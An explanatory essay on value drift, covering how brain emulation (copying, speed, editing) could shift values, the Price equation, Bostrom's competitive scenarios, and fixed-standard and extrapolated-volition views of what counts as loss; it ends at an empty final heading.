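# Value drift in brain emulations and societies: how human values could be lost gradually

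## What value drift is and what brain emulation would change

Value drift is a change over time in what a person, a population or a civilisation ultimately cares about. The change can be for better or worse. Philosophers and futurists study it because they worry that humanity could lose most of what it now cares about without any war or plague, through many changes each too small to alarm anyone. Ordinary societies give some grounds for this worry, because their customs and ideals plainly change. Whole-brain emulation, a technology that does not yet exist, would give more, because it would turn a human mind into software that people could copy, speed up and alter.

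### Values, and how they move

In this literature, a value is something a person wants for its own sake. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) lists humour, love, art, friendship, parenting and sport among such things, and suggests that much of life's meaning depends on enjoying them for themselves. For most people, money is only a means. People choose means according to their beliefs about what will serve their values. A donor to a famine charity might stop giving because she learns that the food never arrived. She has changed a belief and dropped a means, but she still cares about hungry people. If she stops because hungry strangers no longer matter to her, she has changed a value. The two cases look identical from outside, which makes values hard to study, since most evidence about them is evidence about behaviour.

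A person's values can also drift when they come to value a means as an end. For example, a lawyer might start working long hours to support a family, and thirty years later care about the work itself and rather little about the family. The change happens gradually, not on any single day.

A population's values can drift without any such change in its members. Bostrom cites figures from the 1950s showing that women in the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes all birth control, had nine children on average. If Hutterites share a district with people who have smaller families, opposition to birth control will become more common there with each generation, even if every child keeps their parents' opinion.

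Value drift is a loss only relative to some fixed set of values, called reference values here. These might be the values people hold now or the ones they would hold after ideal reflection. The choice determines which changes count as losses. For example, abolition was a loss by the values of an eighteenth-century slave owner.

### From a brain to a running emulation

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Older texts call it an upload, and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an em. The biological person it is modeled on is called the original.

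Making a brain emulation would start with a scan, and scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. In the usual procedure, described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Ideally they will have recorded the brain's activity while it was alive, because a wiring diagram does not show how the cells behave.

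In the next step, reconstruction, software aligns the images, traces each neuron from section to section and marks the synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. Human proofreaders then correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

Modellers must then turn the map into a running model by giving each neuron a set of equations. In the simplest kind of model, a neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed kinds track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. The modellers tune the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches the recordings. They also need rules for plasticity, the way connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear with experience. Without plasticity, an emulation could not learn or make lasting changes to its views.

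Finally a computer runs the equations forward in time, while a simulated or robotic body supplies the senses and carries out the movements.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the diarist would have the memory or report that it had none.

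By late 2026 researchers could map the whole nervous system of an insect, but nobody had faithfully emulated any animal. The largest map of a complete brain, published by an international consortium in September 2026, is of a male fruit fly and contains 166,700 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the reconstruction at the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI to help trace the cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe modelling them as out of reach. There is no fully proofread map of the zebrafish brain yet, and the largest pieces of mouse and human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues found mapped at the level of synapses measured about a cubic millimetre. Biologists have had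 the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, but attempts to emulate its brain activity have failed, according to Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Larger simulations exist, including one of a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. However, its builders worked from databases of cell types and connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*, so it copies no individual mouse. Even so, a researcher who co-wrote the 2025 survey thinks a first human emulation is plausible within a few decades, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

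The most publicised model of 2026 shows why the difference between simulation and emulation matters. In March the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, pauses to groom itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model of about 140,000 simple threshold neurons, a few of whose outputs steer a body with walking controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies. The team set some of the links between brain and body by hand, and plasticity, learning and hormonal change are largely missing. In response, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring of the roundworm to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. It walked very much like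 a fly even though no fly's brain was involved, so lifelike behaviour alone cannot show that a model has captured the animal. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly is not a full copy.

Motives may be the hardest part to capture. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, asks whether a connectome would be enough to reproduce a mind. He finds it reasonable to think that a belief is defined by its function, so anything with the same function would be the same belief. He thinks this is much less plausible for conscious experience and motivational states, and values belong with motives. The fly map gives another reason for care. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, fewer than five per cent of the neurons in the male fly's brain are found only in males or differ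 in form between the sexes, yet males and females respond to the same stimuli in very different ways. If human brains are at all similar, a small error in a scan could leave a person's intelligence intact but change what the person wants.

### What emulation would newly allow

Most of the argument about value drift leaves these difficulties aside and starts from the assumption that faithful emulation works. The biggest change would then be copying. A human child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, by Bostrom's rough estimate, and becomes a different person from its parents. A copy of an emulation would be an adult immediately, with all the skills, memories and loyalties of the original. Bostrom thinks such a population might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single mind would become more than a million in under three weeks. The original mind's values would then be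 an important part of the population's values, even though nobody had been persuaded to adopt them.

An emulation on faster hardware would think faster. At a thousand times human speed, for example, it would live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. It need not age, and stored copies could protect it against accidents, which is why Mandelbaum counts immortality among the hopes people have for the technology. No human has lived to 300, so there is no record of what happens to a person's values over a life that long. Speed would also make drift harder for outsiders to notice. If biological humans inspected a community running at that speed once a year, its members would live through a thousand years between inspections.

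Emulations could also be edited. The strengths of an emulation's connections would be numbers in a computer's memory, so an engineer could alter some of them, run the result, and then keep the changes or restore the saved version. Drugs, schooling and propaganda already change what people want, but their effects can't be undone this way. Bostrom imagines people isolating single faculties, such as language or arithmetic, and joining them to parts of other uploaded minds, perhaps after training the parts to communicate. It is unclear whose values such a composite would have, or whether it would have any.

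### Selection and transmission change

Copying alters the mix of minds in a population. Editing and long experience alter the minds themselves. Both can move the population's average, and to tell them apart it helps to have an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. Give each mind a number z for the trait of interest, and let w be the number of successors it leaves in one round of copying. A mind that simply carries on, uncopied, counts as leaving one successor. Then

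change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

Here W is the average of w, and Δz is the average difference between a mind's successors and the mind itself. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. E is the average over the starting minds. The covariance term is selection, which is negative when minds with a low z leave more successors. The other term is transmission change, which is zero when every successor matches its predecessor exactly.

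Suppose one mind spends 40% of its time on leisure and leaves 1 copy, while another spends 20% on leisure and leaves 3. Average leisure (z) starts at 30%, and the average number of copies (W) is 2. Multiplying each mind's number of copies (w) by its leisure percentage gives 40 and 60, which average 50, so the covariance is 50 − (2 × 30) = −10. Dividing by W gives a change of −5, so average leisure falls to 25%. Counting the copies directly also gives 25%, since (40 + 3 × 20) / 4 = 25. The average falls even though every copy is perfect and no mind has come to like leisure any less.

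If every copy also cuts its leisure by 2 percentage points, the values of w × Δz are −2 and −6. Their average is −4, and dividing that by W gives −2, so average leisure falls to 23%.

Running the example for more rounds reveals a difference that isn't visible after one. The middle column below shows the result if both minds leave equal numbers of copies and each copy trims 2 points.

| Rounds of copying | Selection alone | Transmission change alone | Both |
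|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| 2 | 22% | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 24% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10% | 0.0% |

Selection acts quickly at first but stops once nearly everyone descends from the 20% mind, because it can only favour minds that already exist. Transmission change is slower here but has no such limit, and together the two reduce leisure to almost nothing in ten rounds. Exact copying would therefore limit how far a population could drift, but it would not prevent drift. Editing would remove that limit by continually supplying new kinds of mind for selection to favour.

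The terms can also cancel each other out, so a steady average is only weak evidence that values haven't changed. If each copy in the first round took 5 points more leisure than its predecessor, the average would stay at 30% even though every mind had changed.

The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population but does not explain why the 20% mind leaves more copies. It also carries over any weakness in the chosen measure. Time spent on leisure is a measure of behaviour, and copies that cut it by 2 points because electricity has become expensive may love leisure as much as before.

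### Four views

People disagree about whether the fall from 30% to 23% is bad, and the arithmetic doesn't settle it. Bostrom argues that competition could remove what people value. Others hold that drift is a loss by a fixed standard, however gradual it is. Hanson thinks we should accept that our descendants' values will differ from ours, and some people think changed values are often better. Part of the disagreement is factual, mainly about what competition favours. The deeper question is whether to judge the change by the values people hold now, the values they would hold after careful reflection, or the values of whoever is alive when the change is complete.

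## Bostrom's argument that competition could remove what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom agrees that evolution and human history have brought progress, but he doubts that this tells us much about what comes next. He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that everything happens for the best. People who hold this view expect progress to continue because evolution turned simple replicators into animals that think and feel, and because culture and technology have given billions of people longer and richer lives in the past few centuries.

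Some of life's past success on Earth may have been luck, and it is hard for us to tell how much. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it starts, long before anyone evolves who could ask about it. Everyone who does ask would live on one of the few lucky planets and would look back on an unbroken run of success. They would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded, so we can't tell which is true just from the fact that our own ancestors survived. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, and allows that a close study of evolutionary history might overcome it.

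His main argument would work even if the rise of intelligent life had been almost inevitable, because the conditions that favoured it might not last. He does not number his steps, but they are roughly these:

1. Minds that can copy themselves freely will multiply until resources run short, unless something stops them.
2. From then on, the minds that are best at gaining resources and turning them into more minds will hold a growing share of everything.
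3. Those minds might not be conscious, or might spend no time on anything worth having for its own sake.
4. Some minds of this kind will exist, because a few people would accept such a life from the start or because copies will change over time.
5. So competition alone could remove most of what people value, with no disaster along the way.

Bostrom calls the minds at risk eudaemonic agents, meaning agents that are conscious and spend some of their resources on things like play, art and friendship. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe that future conditions will favour either these agents or their rivals, so he does not predict that eudaemonic agents will lose. He wants to replace confidence with agnosticism, so to refute him a critic would have to show that things will probably go well, not just that they might.

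### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom's first scenario starts from emulated minds whose separate faculties, such as arithmetic or language, can run on their own as modules that firms can sell. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. An emulation that needs its accounts done can then keep its own arithmetic running or rent a better module for a few minutes. It faces the same choice about putting its thoughts into words and eventually about running its own life, since an executive module could scan its goals and manage its affairs more competently than it could. Emulations that insist on doing these things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose ground over time.

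If this continues for long enough, there may be no one left doing the renting. Bostrom suggests the result might resemble a company with no employees. A multinational is more complicated than any of its employees, but most people don't believe it feels anything beyond what the employees feel, and they close companies without remorse. A network of traded modules could be cleverer than anything alive today and run an enormously rich economy, but nobody would be there to benefit. Bostrom doesn't object to the machinery itself, because he thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as one made of neurons.

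Bostrom himself raises a technical reason the scenario could fail. Modules might work well only when engineers tailor them to each other, so that a mathematics module has to fit a particular language module and both have to fit the executive. The most efficient unit might then be about the size of a human mind. He replies that human minds may be the best arrangement only for brains as biology builds them, and that easy copying and fast links between minds could make another arrangement more efficient. Economists since Ronald Coase have studied why firms make some things in-house and buy others. Bostrom mentions that literature as relevant but does not work through it, so he says little about how far outsourcing would go.

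It is also unclear whether competition would remove consciousness. If consciousness is closely connected to useful work, such as handling unfamiliar problems, then whatever does that work might be conscious too. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that superintelligent AI might lack consciousness because it would find everything easy and so have no need for conscious effort. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, replies that she underrates competition, because a superintelligence with equally clever rivals would still find many things hard. If he is right, competition might preserve consciousness, but only if hard thinking has to be conscious in every kind of mind, and nobody knows whether it does.

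### All work and no fun

In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose nearly everything that makes their lives worth living. People enjoy jokes, games and friendship because a taste for them helped our ancestors leave descendants. Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that these tastes will remain an advantage. The fittest mind might be one that works nonstop at something dull, such as improving the eighth decimal place of a measure of output.

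In *Technology will destroy human nature*, the writer Kaj Sotala illustrates the worry with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, let it multiply, and repeatedly moved some of the product to a fresh dish. The strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because it no longer had to build a virus and didn't need most of its genes. Sotala fears that technology will do the same to minds, because each constraint it removes will make some part of human nature unnecessary, and whoever discards that part will gain an advantage.

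The experiment shows how thoroughly selection can strip down a replicator, but the replicator in the dish had nothing to do except copy itself. One of Sotala's readers noticed the same limitation in Tierra, a computer simulation where self-copying programs also shrank quickly. In an economy, an emulation would have to pay for its electricity by doing something that others want, which might require much of a human mind. How much is uncertain and would probably vary by job.

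### Why present leisure may not last

Bostrom thinks people today spend a great deal of time on things that leave no descendants because our dispositions temporarily don't fit the conditions we live in, which he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. This would explain behavior that otherwise looks like evidence against his argument. A man who wanted as many children as possible would give all the sperm he could to sperm banks, but hardly any men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children instead of a wish for offspring in the abstract. Those desires once produced large families, but with contraception they often produce one child or none.

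If technology and society stood still, Bostrom would expect selection to close the gap by spreading either a direct wish for many descendants or a strong dislike of birth control. Some of the differences that selection could act on already exist. Bostrom cites a 2001 study of Western women by K. M. Kirk, in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of education, and Catholic women had about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions. Culture could close the gap faster than genes. Bostrom (2009) points out that the Hutterites, who have nine children per woman, have kept growing although many members leave. If six of a couple's nine children left, the three who stayed would still make the next generation 50% larger than the last, provided they all had families of their own.

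A second part of the argument concerns income. Incomes have risen for two centuries, which seems to refute Thomas Malthus. He argued at the end of the eighteenth century that higher wages would lead workers to raise more children, whose competition for jobs would push wages back down. Bostrom argues that economies have grown faster than populations because most people don't want as many children as they could support, and those who do can have only about one a year and must wait for each to grow up.

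Emulation would immediately remove the biological limit on how fast a population can grow. Suppose an emulation earns a hundred times what its hardware and electricity cost. A copy would pay for itself, so the emulation or an investor makes one. The copy competes for the same work and lowers the wage a little, but another copy is still profitable. Copying continues until the wage falls to the cost of running one more emulation, which is subsistence. If the population doubled every week and the economy doubled every year, average income would fall to a hundredth of its starting level in less than seven weeks. A welfare scheme that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Moving into space would not help for long. Even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, and a population that keeps doubling would eventually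 outgrow them.

Few people would need to take part. A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of one of Bostrom's later books, says it would be enough to find people willing to make copies of themselves that will earn low wages. Another adds that egoists who don't identify with their copies would agree to almost anything on their copies' behalf, and that such people probably exist already.

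A third participant proposes a way to allow free copying without general poverty. Each lineage, meaning a person and all their copies, would get one vote and a fixed income, and would have to support however many copies it made. Anyone who copied recklessly would impoverish only their own lineage. But the lineages that copied most would contain most of the population, so most minds would still be poor. The lineages that kept their leisure would also have to defend their share forever against others that put everything into competing. An authority strong enough to protect them would amount to a singleton, the single top-level decision-maker that Bostrom thinks the problem requires.

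The spread of farming, described in Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is one precedent for a change that competition imposed on nearly everyone. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but an area of farmland fed more people, and the more numerous side tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming, although few of them would have chosen that outcome. Assadi also gives two reasons why competition may seem weaker now than it will be later. Rich countries can afford costly practices, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels (an example he admits is controversial), and technology changes too fast for selection to weed out the institutions that suit each stage badly. Neither protection will last if incomes stop growing and technology settles down.

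The example supports the claim that competition can move humanity in a direction nobody wants. It is weaker evidence that the outcome will be worthless, since farming eventually led to much that people now value. Assadi accepts this and defines his "evolutionary future" without calling it bad. He claims only that being successful and being good are different properties, and that it would be strange if they matched perfectly.

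### Could play and art survive as display?

Disequilibrium can't explain why people made music and told jokes in the Pleistocene, when their habits presumably suited their surroundings. Biologists explain much of this behaviour as costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can bear, so peahens benefit from preferring males with impressive tails. Wit, dancing and expensive parties may similarly advertise intelligence, health or wealth that others can't observe directly. If emulations also needed to impress each other, play and art might survive because they were useful.

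Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives three reasons for doubting it. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and emulations that reproduce by copying don't need mates. They may also have easier ways to prove their worth. A bank would rather see a borrower's accounts than his Rolex, and if auditors could inspect a mind directly, most showing off would be unnecessary. Finally, future signals could as easily resemble a toad's croak as a nightingale's song, because a display can use up a lot of resources without being worth anything in itself. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of property.

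Schwitzgebel is more hopeful, although he agrees with Bostrom that Malthusian competition will probably return. He suggests that sexual selection might favour artistic taste or benevolence, and that selection between groups might favour loyalty and companionship. Bostrom's point about mates is a fair answer to the suggestion about taste, but it does not affect the one about groups, because emulations that trust each other might well outproduce those that don't. Still, useful loyalty might not come with anything like friendship, since a team could be perfectly reliable without its members enjoying each other's company.

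### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Eudaemonic agents could lose to their rivals in two ways. They might lose what they own until they die out, as a less efficient species usually does. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while owning a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

For example, suppose eudaemonic agents start with 99% of all wealth and their rivals with 1%. Everyone earns 6% per period, but the eudaemonic agents spend 1 percentage point of that on play and art, so their wealth grows at only 5%. If growth is continuous, their wealth after t periods is 99 × e^(0.05t) and their rivals' is e^(0.06t). The two are equal when e^(0.01t) = 99, so t = ln 99 / 0.01, or about 460 periods. After about 919 periods, the rivals hold 99% of all wealth and the eudaemonic agents 1%.

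| Periods | Eudaemonic share of wealth | Eudaemonic wealth, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 | 97.3% | 148 |
| 300 | 83.1% | 3.3 million |
| 460 | 50% | 9.7 billion |
| 700 | 8.3% | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| 919 | 1% | 9 × 10^19 |

Nobody would find the first hundred periods alarming. Even at the end, nobody has robbed the eudaemonic agents, and they spend far more on play than they did at the start. Bostrom still calls this kind of outcome a disaster, because the rivals have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to something worthwhile. He was less definite in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he wrote that it might or might not count as a disaster, depending on how much potential was lost. That hesitation seems justified because, as he acknowledges in the 2004 paper, rivals that increase total resources could leave eudaemonic agents better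 off even as their share falls. His example is non-sentient robots that own property.

The table assumes that resources keep growing. Once they stop, a group can expand only by acquiring what someone else has, so property rights become important. If courts enforced them perfectly, eudaemonic agents could keep what they had, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could enforce them so well, especially across cosmic distances. Rich and powerful rivals might steal, or persuade governments to change the law in their favour. Even if there is open conflict, he does not think eudaemonic agents would be certain to die out. The two types would be unlikely to line up on opposite sides, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning alliance and be safe within it, particularly if minds could commit themselves permanently and prove that they had done so.

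Much of the damage could come before any agents declined, because those that foresaw their decline might cut back on play immediately to keep up. Some might lose their taste for play, and others might keep it but suppress it indefinitely.

The example also assumes that the rivals can keep growing at 6% for 919 periods unless their competitors become equally thrifty and postpone their pleasures, which some critics think is possible. A recent mathematical model bears on whether a fast-growing type will keep growing fast. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), programs design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. The fittest programs need not take over, because a very successful program may design poor successors. Average fitness can fall, even towards zero.

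Biologists have found a similar effect in viruses, called survival of the flattest. Suppose one type leaves 3 offspring and mutation ruins half of them, while another leaves 2 and mutation ruins a tenth. The first type has 1.5 working offspring on average and the second has 1.8, so the second wins despite reproducing more slowly. In the same way, perfect workers might lose out if small changes to them usually produced useless workers.

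This probably does not rescue eudaemonic emulations. Harris also proves that fitness will rise to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and if every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself. Emulation would make exact copying easy, so it would nearly meet the second condition. It might not meet it fully, because a copied mind keeps learning, and after thirty years a tireless worker might decide that he would rather do something else. But his employer could restore a version saved before he changed his mind.

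### Would the workers be happy?

Endless work is less grim if the workers love it. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, warns against judging whether they would by imagining ourselves in their place. He also gives little weight to surveys, although people around the world rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4. Engineers could adjust an emulation's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood made emulations most productive.

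Nobody knows which mood would make emulations most productive. People in most times and occupations seem to have been at least moderately happy, which might suggest that moderate happiness helps human minds function. But what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help modified emulations in a virtual office. Bostrom also considers whether cheerfulness evolved because it made people look healthy and confident, and therefore popular. If so, humans may be more cheerful than their work requires, and employers who care only about output might prefer workers who fixate anxiously on avoiding mistakes. He illustrates how bad this could be by imagining someone running flat out on a steep treadmill, whose next break is 49 years away and will also be their death.

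Bostrom also describes a hopeful case. Emulations need never be ill or injured, and because virtual scenery is easy to produce, they could work in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon. If most jobs are done best in a state of joyful eagerness, their world might be close to paradise. He does not say which outcome is more likely, and the evidence he reviews does not settle it. In the longer run, artificial minds might feel neither pleasure nor pain, because a system of motivation without them might work better.

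According to *Superintelligence 18*, the same chapter of Bostrom's book suggests that digital minds might live much like slaves even if they were not enslaved. One participant in the reading group objects that earning a low wage is nothing like being a slave, since most people in history were poor and did not live like slaves. Poor emulations would work long hours, but without hunger, cold or sickness, and in surroundings that we would find luxurious. Someone replies that emulations indifferent to luxury would concentrate better and drive out those who cared about it. This is correct if the luxury is distracting, but a pleasant view costs almost nothing and need not distract anyone. The reply is more convincing for things that take time, such as friendship or raising a child.

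The outcome also depends on who does the selecting. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, Boudry argues that AI development resembles the domestication of animals more than a struggle in the wild, and that people can select AIs for helpfulness as they bred dogs to be friendly. Employers might select emulations in a similar way, which would be a good reason to doubt that emulations would become vicious. But Bostrom's second scenario doesn't require vicious emulations, and mild, willing workers with no other interests would fit it very well.

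Schwitzgebel sees one advantage in a competitive future, since there would always be rivals to outdo and resources to fight over. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom worries about a world so technically advanced that people have nothing difficult and important left to do, and competition would prevent that. But a task can be difficult without being worthwhile, like that of the worker improving the eighth decimal place. Bostrom adds in a footnote that even if every worker were constantly pleased with their condition, the outcome might still be deeply objectionable on other moral grounds.

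## The view that drift is a loss by a fixed standard, however gradual

Almost anyone would dislike a world of endless drudgery or one without conscious minds. Some people go further than Bostrom and hold that value drift would be a loss even if it led to a much more pleasant world. Suppose emulations slowly change their minds over a thousand years and end up contented but no longer care about truth or fairness. On this view, their future is worse than one aimed at what we value now, and it makes no difference whether a conqueror imposed the change or it came about through many friendly conversations.

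This view judges change by the same values no matter who is alive later or what they want. For example, a vegetarian who cares about animals might volunteer to test a new pill, then refuse it when she learns that it would make her stop caring about them. The pill would make it much easier to live up to her values, but the animals she cares about would be no better off.

One reply is that gradual drift feels more like changing our minds than like taking a pill that changes our values. We value honour less than the ancient Greeks did, and hardly anyone thinks of this as a catastrophe. But we would probably feel this way even if something precious had been lost, because the people who would have mourned it are dead.

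In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) distinguishes connectedness from continuity, which helps to explain the feeling. Two parts of a life are connected if direct links join them, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits, and continuous if a chain of such links joins them. A man may remember nothing of a day forty years ago, yet on every day since then he remembered the day before. A civilisation's values could be continuous in the same way without being closely connected. For example, if each generation permanently loses a random 1% of the values it inherits, 37% of the original values will remain after 100 generations and 5% after 300. At 25 years each, 300 generations take 7,500 years, which emulations running at a thousand times human speed would live through in seven and a half calendar years. Real values don't come in equal units, and people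 sometimes revive old ones, but in this example every generation agrees with its parents about almost everything, so nobody ever sees a break.

### Is drift bad by definition?

Some defenders of the view make it true by definition. They say that a change counts as significant value drift only if it is bad.

People who hold this view are right that no neutral judge has to confirm the loss. Valuing something partly means preferring futures that contain it, so people who value fairness will consider a future without it worse. They can say so without claiming that their values are objectively correct.

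But we can't use the definition to work out which real changes count as drift. To find out whether the decline of honour was drift, we would first have to know whether it was bad, which is what we wanted to find out. A change in values might also leave the future no worse by present standards, perhaps because it hardly affects what people do or because present values favour it. Many people, for example, would rather their descendants made up their own minds than copied their ancestors under pressure. The neutral definition of drift avoids these problems because it leaves open which changes are losses.

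### Present desires or considered ones

The simplest fixed standard is whatever people want today, but people often want things because they are mistaken. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. If someone gives Fred box A, he gets the box he asked for but not the diamond he wanted.

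Yudkowsky's alternative is the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". He proposed it as the aim for a superintelligent AI, which would work out what this volition is from detailed models of human minds, but it can also serve as a set of reference values.

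The extrapolation would start from each person as they are and estimate what they would think if they learned the relevant facts, reflected for a year, or grew up for another fifty years in the company of others. It would also take account of their wish to be better. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so his extrapolated wishes would not include it. The final step would look for wishes that many people's extrapolations share. It would consider how strong and clear each preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

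Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust a person's extrapolated wishes. Spread is how unpredictable the wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict each other, and distance is how hard they are to explain to the person as they are now. He would let very distant selves forbid things more easily than demand them. If there were an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have.

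This standard leads to quite different conclusions about drift than one based on present desires. A change that shocked everyone now alive could be no loss if they would have favoured it after enough thought, and a change could be a loss even if everyone welcomed it, if they did so out of ignorance.

Nobody can do the calculation. Yudkowsky warns people not to guess at a friend's extrapolated wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, since humans are bad at such guesses and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. There might also be no single answer. If two equally careful ways of reflecting reach different conclusions, our present values don't settle which is the standard. Yudkowsky would leave options open where the extrapolations diverge, and he accepts several possible endpoints if each is a good place to live. That seems sensible, but it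 means that some drift between those endpoints would be harmless.

### How much a small change could cost

Yudkowsky has also argued that value is fragile, meaning that the loss of one component could make the whole future worthless. On this view, even slow drift is worrying, because a small change in values could make a large difference to the future. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes through Yudkowsky's examples. A mind that never got bored might replay its single best experience forever. People who didn't care about contact with reality might live in machines that gave them the false feeling of having found love or made a discovery. If consciousness went, nobody would be there to enjoy anything, as in Bostrom's economy of mindless modules. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry, compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly,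 which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. If the value of the future is their sum, losing one component removes a tenth of the total. If it is their product, losing one reduces the total to zero, and lowering all ten from 1 to 0.9 reduces it by 65%, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35. Consciousness looks like a factor in a product, because without it nobody enjoys the rest. Humour looks more like a term in a sum, because a world without jokes would be sadder than ours but could still contain love and music. Carlsmith, following Katja Grace, notes that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small change, so they don't show that every small change is ruinous.

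Carlsmith reconstructs a more general argument without endorsing it. Two goals can recommend the same actions in ordinary life but different actions when someone pursues either goal to an extreme. He borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split. Religious moralists and utilitarians agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to an extreme, religious morality might have everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, while utilitarianism might fill the universe with rats on heroin.

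This argument assumes that something will pursue a single goal extremely hard. An agent with total power might do so, but a population of emulations that drifted slowly while still disagreeing and trading with each other probably would not. Fragility is therefore a better reason to avoid handing the future to one agent with slightly wrong values than to fear slow drift in general. Slow drift would become dangerous in the same way if it wore away a component that everything else depends on, or if a group whose values had already drifted later took control. The loss might then be permanent, since people who had completely lost a value would not want it back.

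### What the people of 1800 could have said

Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many white people would be horrified that federal law had settled the status of black people for every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. If these Americans had treated their values as the fixed standard, they would have called the next two centuries a disaster. Yudkowsky thinks something about the far future is certain to horrify us too, however well things go.

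A defender of the fixed standard can accept that the people of 1800 would have been right that the future was worse by their values, and that we are right that it is better by ours. This position is consistent, but it gives the people of 1800 as good a reason to stop us as we have to stop our descendants. It also gives people who don't already hold our values no reason to adopt them.

The reflective standard has a better answer. Perhaps slave owners who knew more and thought longer would have turned against slavery. If so, abolition was a loss by the values they actually held, but not by their considered values. This is plausible for someone who believed that black people were not fully human, because the belief was false and evidence could have corrected it. It is less plausible for a man who knew his slaves were people and wanted the money. Yudkowsky's extrapolation would draw on the man's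 wish to be a better person, but that wish may have been weak. Nobody can now check how many slave owners were of each type.

The two standards could also conflict in practice. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "last judge" to guard against a terrible mistake. The judge would look at the future that an AI had extrapolated and answer only yes or no. But a judge from 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might well have said no.

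### Whose values?

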